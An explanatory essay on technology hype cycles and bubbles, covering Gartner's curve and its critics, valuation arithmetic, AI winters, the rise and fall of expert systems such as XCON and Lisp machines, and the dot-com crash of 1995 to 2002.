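# Hype cycles in AI and the lessons of the dot-com crash for selling and adopting machine-learning products

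## What hype cycles, bubbles and AI winters are

The hype cycle is the claim that expectations of a new technology surge, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. The research firm Gartner has drawn this cycle as a curve since 1995 and sells yearly charts that place technologies along it. A bubble is a period in which an asset's price is higher than its expected future cash flows justify. An AI winter is a period in which interest in artificial intelligence (AI) and funding for it fall sharply after disappointment. AI has gone through several rounds of enthusiasm and retreat since it became a research field in 1956. Internet shares went through one very large round, the dot-com boom and crash, between 1995 and 2002.

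A hype cycle describes what people expect of a technology, and a bubble describes what investors pay for it, though writers often use these terms interchangeably. How much people use the technology is a separate matter. Organisations usually begin with a pilot, which is a limited trial, and only some pilots lead to deployment, which is routine use in real work. Adoption is the spread of deployment across organisations or people.

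Expectations, prices and use can move in different directions. In June 2024 Gartner judged that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had passed its peak of expectations. In the same report Gartner put investment in AI at a new high, as 404 Media noted in *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. Use can also trail far behind intentions. Gartner (October 2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

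### Gartner's curve

The idea behind the curve is older than Gartner's version. In 1992 Howard Fosdick published an article in *Enterprise Systems Journal* with a graph in which publicity for an innovation peaks well before it is any use to a company's IT department. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the graph for a 1995 report, according to David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain ventures.

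In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) start the curve at the technology trigger (Gartner now calls it the innovation trigger), which may be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist by then. Press coverage then drives expectations towards the peak of inflated expectations. The first products come out on the way up and tend to be expensive and hard to use. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. A few aggressive companies run pilots while most others watch. Near the peak, many small vendors enter the market, and the venture capitalists who backed the earliest ones may start looking for a buyer.

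Customers then try to make the first products do more than they can, the press turns hostile, and expectations fall into the trough of disillusionment. Vendors fail or merge, but trials continue, and the surviving vendors use what they learn to build better products. These products move the technology up the slope of enlightenment, as more companies find out where it works and where it doesn't. At the plateau of productivity, the product works with little setup, and mainstream customers start buying it.

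Very few organisations use the technology during most of the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn put adoption at almost nothing at the peak, below 5% of the potential market in the trough, and about 30% where the plateau begins. The steepest rise and fall on the chart therefore take place among people who mostly have no experience of the product.

The hype-cycle curve is the sum of two others. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe the first as a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rises through excitement and social contagion and falls once limitations become obvious. The second is an S-curve of maturity, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the technology approaches its inherent limits. The sum rises and dips with the bell curve, then rises again as the S-curve comes to dominate.

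The left and right halves of the hype cycle chart measure somewhat different things. Gartner (May 2026), introducing its chart for agentic AI, defines the vertical axis as expectations, but Linden and Fenn explain that analysts place a young technology mainly by its level of hype and give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption later on. Gartner also uses stock-market activity, media citations and client enquiries to position an innovation, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. A technology's place on the chart is therefore not independent evidence of whether investors are overpaying for it.

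### Does the curve hold?

The curve is hard to test because its timing varies so much. In 2003 Gartner allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. In May 2026 it wrote that three to five years was common and that some innovations "fall off along the way". Its analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last from 10 to 30 years. A technology that has spent eight years in the trough may have failed or may just be slow, and a buyer cannot tell which from the curve.

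Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009 and how Gartner treated the 46 technologies on them. They tested three more closely: tidal power, solar photovoltaics and a type of power plant that turns fuel such as coal into gas before burning it. For each, they compared Gartner's results with the numbers of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the company to base the chart on a mathematical model so that analysts could quantify their assessments. Three technologies from one industry are a small sample for judging a general pattern, but the criticism is stronger against Gartner's method of placing technologies on the chart, which relied on consensus among its analysts.

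In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts. He began with the first, from 1995. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming became ubiquitous, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition turned out to be decades from maturity. His main analysis covered all seventeen emerging-technologies charts from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage reproduced in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

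Mullany attributed the curve's popularity to people unconsciously remembering past predictions as better than they were, and remembering technologies that survived far more easily than ones that failed. The charts also have gaps. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 but had never appeared at the peak.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work by tracing technologies through Gartner's charts over time and adding new calculations. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover, including carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers. Together, these estimates suggest that only about half of the technologies entered the trough at all. Cloud computing, for instance, grew without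 a period of euphoria or a bust.

These figures are rough. They depend on Gartner's own placements, which Steinert and Leifer criticised, and some technologies that the journalists counted as failures may yet recover. The Economist also quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls the underlying material "vibe-based data". Even so, its estimate that the odds of a recovery are about four in ten weakens a common sales argument. A vendor whose product has fallen out of favour may tell customers that the trough comes before the recovery.

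Gartner never claimed that every technology would succeed. Linden and Fenn described technologies that go extinct before the plateau, "ghosts" that work but attract too few users, and "phoenixes" that repeat the cycle many times, among which they listed AI. Their report predates Gartner's 2018 guide, whose category "obsolete before plateau" Gerard treats as a late admission that technologies can fail. However, Linden and Fenn's report also states that most technologies will "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, which The Economist's count contradicts.

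The curve is easier to defend as a planning aid. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to buy a technology just because it is in fashion, or ignore it just because it is out of fashion. They suggest that even adventurous companies adopt a technology before the trough only if it is strategically important to them. This advice does not assume that every technology will recover. They also recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center has defended the curve by arguing that Gartner's judgement, though "not specifically based on data", often matches that of other elite observers. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but experts who follow the same news can make the same mistakes.

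### Bubbles, and why they are hard to recognise

With share prices the question of excessive expectations becomes more exact, though no easier to settle. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, start from a standard equation:

**price = fundamental value + bubble component**

Fundamental value is the cash investors can expect from an asset, discounted for delay and risk. The bubble component is the rest of the price, which buyers pay because they expect to resell the asset for more.

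Nobody can observe the fundamental value. Suppose a company will generate $1 of cash per share next year, and its investors require a 10% annual return. One analyst expects the cash to grow by 30% a year up to year ten, and another expects 10%. Both expect 3% a year after that. The share trades at $82.

| Growth up to year ten | Cash in year 2 | Cash in year 10 | Fundamental value today | Bubble component |
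|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | $1.30 | $10.60 | $82 | none |
| 10% a year | $1.10 | $2.36 | $22 | about $60 |

The price is right under the first forecast and more than three and a half times too high under the second. Yet the forecasts differ by only 20 cents of cash per share in year two. Nearly three quarters of the $82 comes from cash due after year ten, so most of the evidence about which forecast is right will not exist for a long time.

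When a price is far above an analyst's estimate, either the market or the analyst may be wrong. Wang and Chen attribute the general point to the economist Eugene Fama, who argued that every test of whether a market prices assets correctly also tests the researcher's model of what returns investors should expect. Even investors who are confident that they have found a bubble may be unable to correct it. They can sell short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, but they lose money if the price keeps rising in the meantime. Some prefer to hold the overpriced shares and hope to sell before the price falls.

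A bubble can persist even among investors who understand it, provided it keeps growing. In the example, investors who want a 10% return will hold the $60 bubble component only if they expect it to be worth $66 in a year. If they see a one in four chance that it will vanish by then, they need it to reach $88 if it survives. The more likely a collapse, the faster the price must rise while the bubble lasts. An outsider sees an accelerating share price, just as they would if the company's prospects were rapidly improving.

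Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You (2019) studied industries whose share prices had risen steeply and found, as Wang and Chen report, that sharp run-ups predict a higher probability of a crash but not necessarily lower average returns. For example, if four of ten such industries then lost half their value and the other six gained 50%, an investor who held all ten equally would still make 10%. Selling after every run-up would avoid the crashes but also miss the gains. A run-up is therefore a reasonable warning of danger but a poor basis for calling a particular boom a bubble.

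### AI winters

An AI winter is a period when research money and interest in AI decline. The term dates from 1984, when researchers at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence debated whether the boom at the time would end in one. A winter need not coincide with a fall in the stock market.

Historians and journalists do not agree on when the AI winters happened. The Economist places them in the 1970s and the 1990s. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen published illustrations of AI's history, rescaled each one to run from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest), and combined them. The illustrations typically show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet in the second half of that period, research boomed on the Semantic Web, a project to structure web pages so that software could reason about their content and act for users. Its methods came directly from traditional AI, but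 the standard classification of computer science files it under information systems. The illustrations do not measure spending, so they cannot show that the winter was imaginary, but they do suggest that the name "AI" can fall out of favour while closely related work flourishes under another name.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also argue that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own cycle. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple computing units, were outside mainstream AI for a long time before they came to dominate it. On this view, a winter begins when several cycles decline at the same time, and a technique that failed in one cycle may succeed in a later one.

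### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model in which technologies boom and crash without any outside shock. Each technology has a supply, a demand, a level of investment and a ceiling on demand, which they call market capacity. Four equations govern how these change over time:

- Change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply
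- Change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand ÷ ceiling) − *α* × supply × demand
- Change in investment = *α* × supply × demand − *c* × investment
- Change in ceiling = *σ* × (neighbours' demand − own demand), or zero if that is negative

In the feedback loop, sales attract investment when supply meets demand, and that investment creates more supply. The extra supply uses up demand faster than demand can recover, so sales drop and investment falls. Supply then shrinks, demand builds up again and the loop restarts. Growth in one technology also raises the ceiling, or potential market, for related technologies, as the transistor did across the computer industry.

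The outcome depends mainly on *α*, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and *σ*, the rate at which growth spreads between technologies. When both are 0.001, demand overshoots, falls back and settles, much like the first part of Gartner's curve followed by a plateau. When *σ* is raised to 0.005, the network goes through irregular booms and busts until demand finally collapses to zero. In this case the ceiling keeps rising, so later booms and busts are generally larger than earlier ones. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged widely, so even a correct model of this kind would be of little use for predicting when a crash will happen.

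The assumptions are restrictive. The main simulations contain ten technologies with identical parameters, each linked to about five others. The ceiling can never fall. The equations have no share prices, no debt and no separate variable for expectations, so investors respond only to sales, not to forecasts. This leaves out much of what distinguishes a bubble from an ordinary business cycle.

The policy advice is also hard to reconcile with the results. Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment and more diffusion of knowledge between fields. In their simplest model, which has no investment, diffusion prolongs growth, but in the full model, raising the diffusion rate tips the network into boom and bust. They partly answer this by arguing that a few heavily connected hubs make crashes more likely, so open standards that spread the connections more evenly could steady the network.

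Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's parameters to illustrate typical behaviour rather than fitting them to data. They then compared the resulting curves by eye with long-run trends in computer chips and language models, and with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership recorded on a blockchain) from 2017 to 2021. The token market shows similar jagged peaks and collapses, but many other mechanisms could produce them. They conclude that a new AI winter is "structurally plausible", but do not estimate how likely it is or when it might come.

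## Machine translation and expert systems: two AI busts, 1954 to 1993

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer program that translated Russian into English. Newspapers wrote about a "robot brain", though the program had a vocabulary of only 250 words and its makers had selected the 49 sentences it translated. The US government, which wanted to read Soviet documents and scientific papers quickly, began to fund machine translation heavily.

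The demonstration showed little about how well a program would translate text that nobody had selected for it. Many words have several meanings, and a translator needs to know what a sentence is about to choose between them. Researchers underestimated how hard this would be for a machine. In 1964 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate the lack of progress. In 1966 the committee compared machine translation with human translation, as a buyer would, and reported that machine translation cost more, took longer and was less accurate. Funding stopped after about $20 million of spending.

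The applied mathematician James Lighthill reached a similarly harsh verdict on British AI research in 1973. His main argument was that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because of combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. For 20 steps there are 10²⁰, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning. After the report, AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

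Historians disagree about how much these reports mattered. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also became stricter in the 1970s and ended a speech-recognition programme worth $3 million a year. But a 1969 law already required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose, so Lighthill's report was at most an extra reason. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. That is good evidence that the field kept growing, though it does not show that the large laboratories kept their funding.

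### How an expert system works

Expert systems offered a way round combinatorial explosion. A program with enough knowledge about a narrow subject can often go straight to the right next step instead of searching through the alternatives.

An expert system has three parts: a set of if-then rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an inference engine. The engine compares the rules with the facts, picks one rule whose conditions are all true, and carries out its action, which changes the facts. It then starts again, and stops when no rule applies. (Some systems work backwards instead, from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.)

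Here are three invented rules for checking computer orders:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a processor and a disk drive, and the processor fills the only cabinet.

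| Cycle | Facts | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk drive, no controller | 1 | Engine adds a controller |
| 2 | Controller without a slot, cabinet full | 3 | Engine adds a second cabinet |
| 3 | Controller without a slot, free slot in the second cabinet | 2 | Engine places the controller |
| 4 | Every part has a place | None | Engine stops |

The facts, rather than a programmer, determined that the rules ran in the order 1, 3, 2. This makes it easy to add a rule without redesigning the program, but also easy to overlook mistakes. If the manufacturer launches a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will add a controller that the customer doesn't need, and rule 3 may then add a cabinet to hold it. Somebody has to notice this and rewrite rule 1, because an expert system of this kind does not learn from data.

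Collecting the rules was a separate job, done by "knowledge engineers". They interviewed specialists, wrote draft rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialists whenever the answers were wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. His group also found that it could take the rules out of a finished system and reuse the engine, as it did with Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. Companies later sold such engines as "shells", which customers had to fill with their own rules.

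### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers from hundreds of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, staff had to add any missing parts and work out where the 90 or so components should go. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this task and failed. A rule-based program, first named R1 and later XCON, succeeded and became the standard evidence that expert systems saved money.

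John McDermott, who designed the program, gave an unusually frank account of the project in *The Formative Years* (1981). Digital would not pay for a prototype at first, so his team at Carnegie Mellon University built one in about three person-months. The team started with the new VAX-11/780, which had about 400 supported components. Digital's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many and were a bigger problem for the company. In hindsight, McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted the program if the team had started with a PDP-11.

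The prototype could configure simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the number of rules had tripled.

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Team added special cases after talking to Digital's experts |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Team rewrote the program and removed redundant rules |
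| December 1980 | About 850 | Team added missing knowledge and new abilities, such as planning the floor layout |
| 1987 | About 6,200 | Digital had used and extended the program for seven years |

The special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. The first successful demonstration used about 4% as many rules as Digital was maintaining eight years later.

In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and most in details that human staff did not usually work out. Digital decided to put the program into regular use and expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The problems were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and complaints where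 nothing was wrong. The first three kinds suggest that the program itself was at fault in roughly a quarter of orders. The 50 test orders had been too few to show the variety the program would face in regular use.

One complaint was about a feature that worked as intended. A main reason for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which were about a fifth of the total. But when a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so diagrams showing parts the customer had not ordered were no use. The team changed the program to configure such orders twice, with and without the missing parts. Nobody had looked closely at how the factories would use the program until after the test.

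In 1980 Digital planned a support group of 12 people for XCON: five to maintain the program, three to collect component data, three to fit XCON into the company's procedures, and one to manage the group. Maintenance then grew with the product range. Wright (1993) reported Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. With 6,200 rules, a 50% rate means about 60 rule changes a week. By 1987 the program had become so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. According to Haigh, the company had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems in 1989.

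Digital said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts give $40 million as the total for XCON's first six years, or less than $7 million a year. At an assumed $100,000 each, 59 staff would cost about $6 million a year, a small part of the larger annual figure but most of the smaller one. Both figures also depend on the company's own estimate of what it would have spent otherwise. XCON probably did pay for itself, since Digital kept extending it for years. But few other companies had a task so well defined, so frequent and so expensive to get wrong, and few could employ dozens of specialists to maintain the rules.

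### Selling expertise

Vendors of expert systems argued that software could replace scarce, expensive experts. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites the usual estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the field by 1985. Researchers founded companies such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and the Carnegie Group, which sold shells and consulting. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and John McDermott founded one.

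Advice to buyers changed quickly. Chang (1983) and two fellow consultants told members of the Butler Cox Foundation, a London-based research service for companies, that expert systems were still primitive and unlikely to revolutionise data processing within five years. Four years later, the foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) warned members that they had only a limited time to gain an advantage from the technology. The cautious forecast held up better. Wall Street had expected a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

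Shells were a weak product because they left customers to find out what their experts knew and turn it into rules, which was most of the work of building an expert system. Senator argues that the shell business failed because customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their industry. A polished demonstration could hide how much work remained. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former software analyst recalls that the usual demonstration of IntelliCorp's main product was a screen of dials that would now pass for a simple business dashboard. He also remembers rules as hard to debug and maintain.

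Some customers became more careful as they gained experience. In *Trends in the marketing of expert system technology*, Teschler described companies that had begun to treat each project as a capital expenditure and ask for a cost justification. This was bad for vendors who depended on enthusiasm, but it did not mean customers were giving up on rule-based systems.

### Government programmes and the 1984 warnings

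Governments added to the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and cost more than $400 million over ten years. It aimed to build computers that were designed for logical reasoning and that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a large American response, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He had a commercial interest in the spending he recommended, but many others shared his fear of Japan. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme.

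DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It promised Congress military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. The programme's planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were nearly ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster hardware. If the methods were not ready, more computing power would not make the applications work.

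At the 1984 meeting of AI researchers where the term "AI winter" came up, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on the danger of excessive expectations. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. In McDermott's worst case for the next five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He thought this unlikely, even in a milder form, but wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

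Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought press coverage was irrelevant and large companies were the real danger. They were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so many of the new staff had done little more than read a book. When these groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to tell senior defence officials that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing. He recommended asking any company starting an AI effort, "When do you expect what?"

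John McDermott, XCON's designer, was much less worried. He argued that disappointed customers would become better informed, not hostile, if a reasonable share of projects worked. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful systems other than XCON. McDermott named three but did not know how widely their owners used them or how much money they saved. He was more confident only about Digital, which had four or five smaller systems in use. The exchange shows how little evidence of adoption there was while companies were spending heavily.

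Other speakers expected something between a boom and a collapse. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" and said that useful products would be about 10% AI and 90% other things. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shakeout among the companies that sold AI computers and expert systems, but thought that government funding would last and probably grow. When an audience member asked whether DARPA might abandon speech recognition again, as it had in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances at "nil".

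Haigh thinks Drew McDermott's worst case was coming true by the end of the decade, though the bust was not quite as complete as that suggests. The Fifth Generation project ran until 1992, and several of the start-ups survived into the late 1990s. Ohlander was right about the shakeout but too optimistic about government funding.

### Why the Lisp machines stopped selling

The hardware companies collapsed first. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language suited to manipulating symbols and lists, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold similar machines. Customers paid for speed and for excellent programming tools.

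Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, so they could spread the cost of developing faster machines more widely, and makers of Lisp machines could not keep up. Software companies then brought Lisp to the cheaper workstations. By 1987 some desktop computers were as powerful as Lisp machines, and the market for the special hardware, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had both failed by the early 1990s, and the two larger companies had left the business. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis about the AI companies of the 1980s, also blames costly hardware and the companies' failure to respond to the personal computer and manage expectations.

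Customers had never needed a Lisp machine to run a finished expert system. XCON, for example, ran on Digital's own general-purpose computers. Its original Lisp-based engine took about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX, and in 1981 John McDermott expected a version in a conventional language to take about a minute and a half. Lisp was convenient while a program's design kept changing, but a company that wanted to run the finished program at dozens of sites had good reason to move it to cheaper machines.

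*What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes a similar case at Nokia, where a tool for designing radio circuits never got far beyond its pilot, partly because Lisp tied it to an expensive workstation. Nokia then rewrote the tool's graphical interface for Windows, and the interface found regular users.

### How the government programmes ended

DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh attributes the wider retreat from Strategic Computing to disappointing projects, budget cuts and a decision by the agency's leaders to concentrate on high-performance numerical computing. This explanation does not include the complaints from company presidents that Schank had feared. The programme failed to deliver most of what DARPA had promised Congress, but speech recognition made good progress, and the vehicle research that DARPA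 had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work on self-driving cars.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching many of its goals. It had built computers specialised for logic programming, and Japan's computer industry showed little interest in selling them. Like the makers of Lisp machines, it had relied on special hardware while ordinary computers were improving rapidly. AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline was not worldwide.

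### What happened to the systems

A vendor's failure does not show that its customers stopped using its products. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and telephoned to find out what had happened to an important subset of them. By 1992, about a third were still thriving, while companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

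Gill concluded that poor technical or economic performance was generally not the reason. Users did not accept some systems. In other cases the developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. One of these problems can lead to another. If the only person who understands the rules leaves, a system that worked well will soon give outdated answers, and its users will stop trusting it.

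The survival rate calls for some caution because the catalogue contained systems that companies had been willing to publicise and probably left out less successful ones. There was also no comparison group of ordinary software, some of which would have disappeared within five years too. The line between technical and managerial failure is less clear than Gill suggests. A program that needs scarce specialists to change half its rules every year has a technical weakness, even if it fails because a manager did not replace those specialists.

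Other evidence on use is mixed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. But companies rarely publish articles about systems they have switched off, and Gill's results show that a system that succeeded in 1987 may not have lasted until 1992. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found that they used expert systems very little, and often for routine work.

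Nearly all the publications about those 440 systems appeared from 1986 onwards, so many companies were describing working systems just as the market for AI tools was collapsing. A trade newsletter from Cutter Information Corp. similarly reported in early 1990 that users were becoming more confident, although the number of tool vendors had shrunk in 1987 and 1988. The editors admitted that their methods were "less than scientific", but the delay is plausible because companies needed years to build and introduce a system, while investors could leave at once.

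### Failure or absorption?

Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, notes that ordinary computers caught up with Lisp machines. By the late 1980s, a desktop computer could run a rule engine such as CLIPS, which NASA had developed. On this account, the bust partly reflects a fall in the price of the technology. A company that moved its rules from a Lisp machine to a desktop computer spent much less on AI but could keep using its expert system.

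Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, which fits the view that expert systems succeeded and became ordinary software. He considers the stand-alone expert system a dead end because large companies kept their essential information in databases, and rules were useful only if they worked closely with those databases. For example, several people may handle an airline reservation over several days, and a separate program that advises one of them solves only a small part of the problem.

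The absorption view is persuasive for rules as a programming technique, but less so for the original promise to replace experts. Nurminen and colleagues followed eight of Nokia's most influential expert systems, begun between 1986 and 1990. Some did what their designers had intended. One configured several hundred telephone-exchange deliveries, and Nokia retired it only when that business declined. Others are hard to call successful expert systems, because the automated expertise fell out of use while the rest of the software survived. Users of a project-planning tool mostly ignored its automatic scheduling and arranged tasks by hand, which gave them more freedom. A radio-circuit tool kept its interface but lost its design rules, which had been easy to write for a prototype but very hard to maintain.

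The companies that created the market for expert systems gained little when rules became an ordinary feature of business software. By then, much of the revenue was going to companies such as Oracle. Haigh compares the expert-system companies with those that sold relational databases, which also began as ambitious research and reached customers through start-ups with university connections. The database companies prospered by making their software basic equipment in every large organisation. Most buyers of expert systems struggled to develop the skills to use them, and had to hire new experts even though the software was meant to reduce their dependence on experts.

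## Internet companies in the dot-com crash, 1995 to 2002

The dot-com boom was much larger than the AI boom of the 1980s, and far more people lost money in it, because anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in an internet company. It began on 9 August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of a popular web browser, first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The usual measure of the boom is the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most young American technology companies listed.

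| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 1995 | 1,005 | Netscape's IPO |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,132 | Peak, during the day's trading |
| 23 September 2002 | 1,185 | Index is 77% below the peak |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114 | Lowest close |

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that investors lost $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not return to its peak until January 2018.

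*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) shows that venture capitalists funded about 50 internet start-ups a quarter until mid-1998, and 490 in the first quarter of 2000. Internet IPOs peaked at 44 in the third quarter of 1999. Share prices often jumped on the first day of trading. Shares in theGlobe.com, a site for online communities, rose 606% on their first day (Smith, 2025, *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*). *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) found that the average first-day gain for internet IPOs between January 1998 and April 2000 was 96%. This gain went to investors who had received shares at the offer price. At that average gain, a company that raised $50 million had sold shares that were worth $98 million by the end of the day.

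Meanwhile the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, according to Smith. When safe bonds pay more, investors also require a higher return on shares. This hurts fast-growing companies most, because most of the cash that investors expect from them is far in the future. A simple formula for a share whose dividend grows steadily shows the effect:

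**value = annual dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)**

A share that pays a $1 dividend, growing by 8% a year, is worth $50 to an investor who requires a 10% return and $33 to one who requires 11%. If the dividend grows by only 2% a year, the same increase in required return lowers the share's value from $12.50 to $11.11. Higher rates therefore help to explain why technology shares fell more than others. They do not explain the timing, since the Nasdaq kept climbing for months after the first increases, or the full extent of its 77% fall.

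Internet shares collapsed quickly. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet companies, which starts at 100 at the end of 1997, fell from 1,030 to 430 between 1 March and 30 April 2000. New funding fell more slowly. Twenty-seven venture-backed internet companies went public in the second and third quarters of 2000, but none did in the fourth. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The companies that had built telecom networks for the expected internet traffic also collapsed.

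### Selling growth

Many internet companies told investors that the first company to grow large would own its market. Toby Lenk, chief executive of the online toy shop eToys, said, "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand." At $86 a share, eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the profitable chain Toys "R" Us. eToys' sales for 1999 were about $30 million, the amount Toys "R" Us sold in a day. By March 2001 eToys shares cost nine cents, and the company closed.

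The strategy, called "get big fast", makes sense in some markets. An auction site attracts buyers because it has many sellers, and sellers because it has many buyers, so a small rival starts out less useful to both. But an online toy store doesn't have this advantage, because its toys are no better when more people shop there. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that the business press was much more positive about moving first than the academic work behind the idea, and rarely published dissent.

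Since few of these companies had profits, investors looked at how many people visited their websites. Several studies found that web traffic helped predict internet share prices even after accounting for ordinary financial measures. But a company can buy visitors. Suppose a company spends $100 on advertising to gain each customer, who then brings in $30 of profit before that expense. The company loses $70 on every customer. But if investors value similar companies at $1,000 per customer, the $100 of advertising adds $1,000 to the company's market value. It can then sell more shares and buy more advertising.

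Much of this money went to other internet companies. Start-ups advertised on one another's sites and bought software and web design from one another, so money that one company raised in its IPO became another's revenue. The sales were real, but they depended on investors continuing to fund the customers. When the funding stopped, even strong companies lost business. Yahoo, which sold advertising to many start-ups, saw its revenue fall by about a third in 2001.

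Investors took a long time to find out whether the "get big fast" strategy worked. At Christmas 1998, online sales beat a widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion. *Fortune* magazine reported that companies were "making money out there in cyberspace", although they were losing money despite their sales. Retailers concluded that they needed more servers, more advertising and better customer service. Their sales doubled or tripled the following Christmas, but few made a profit, and it became harder to explain the losses as a temporary effect of growth. Julie Wainwright, chief executive of the online pet shop Pets.com, had predicted a "make-it-or-break-it Christmas", and her company closed in November 2000.

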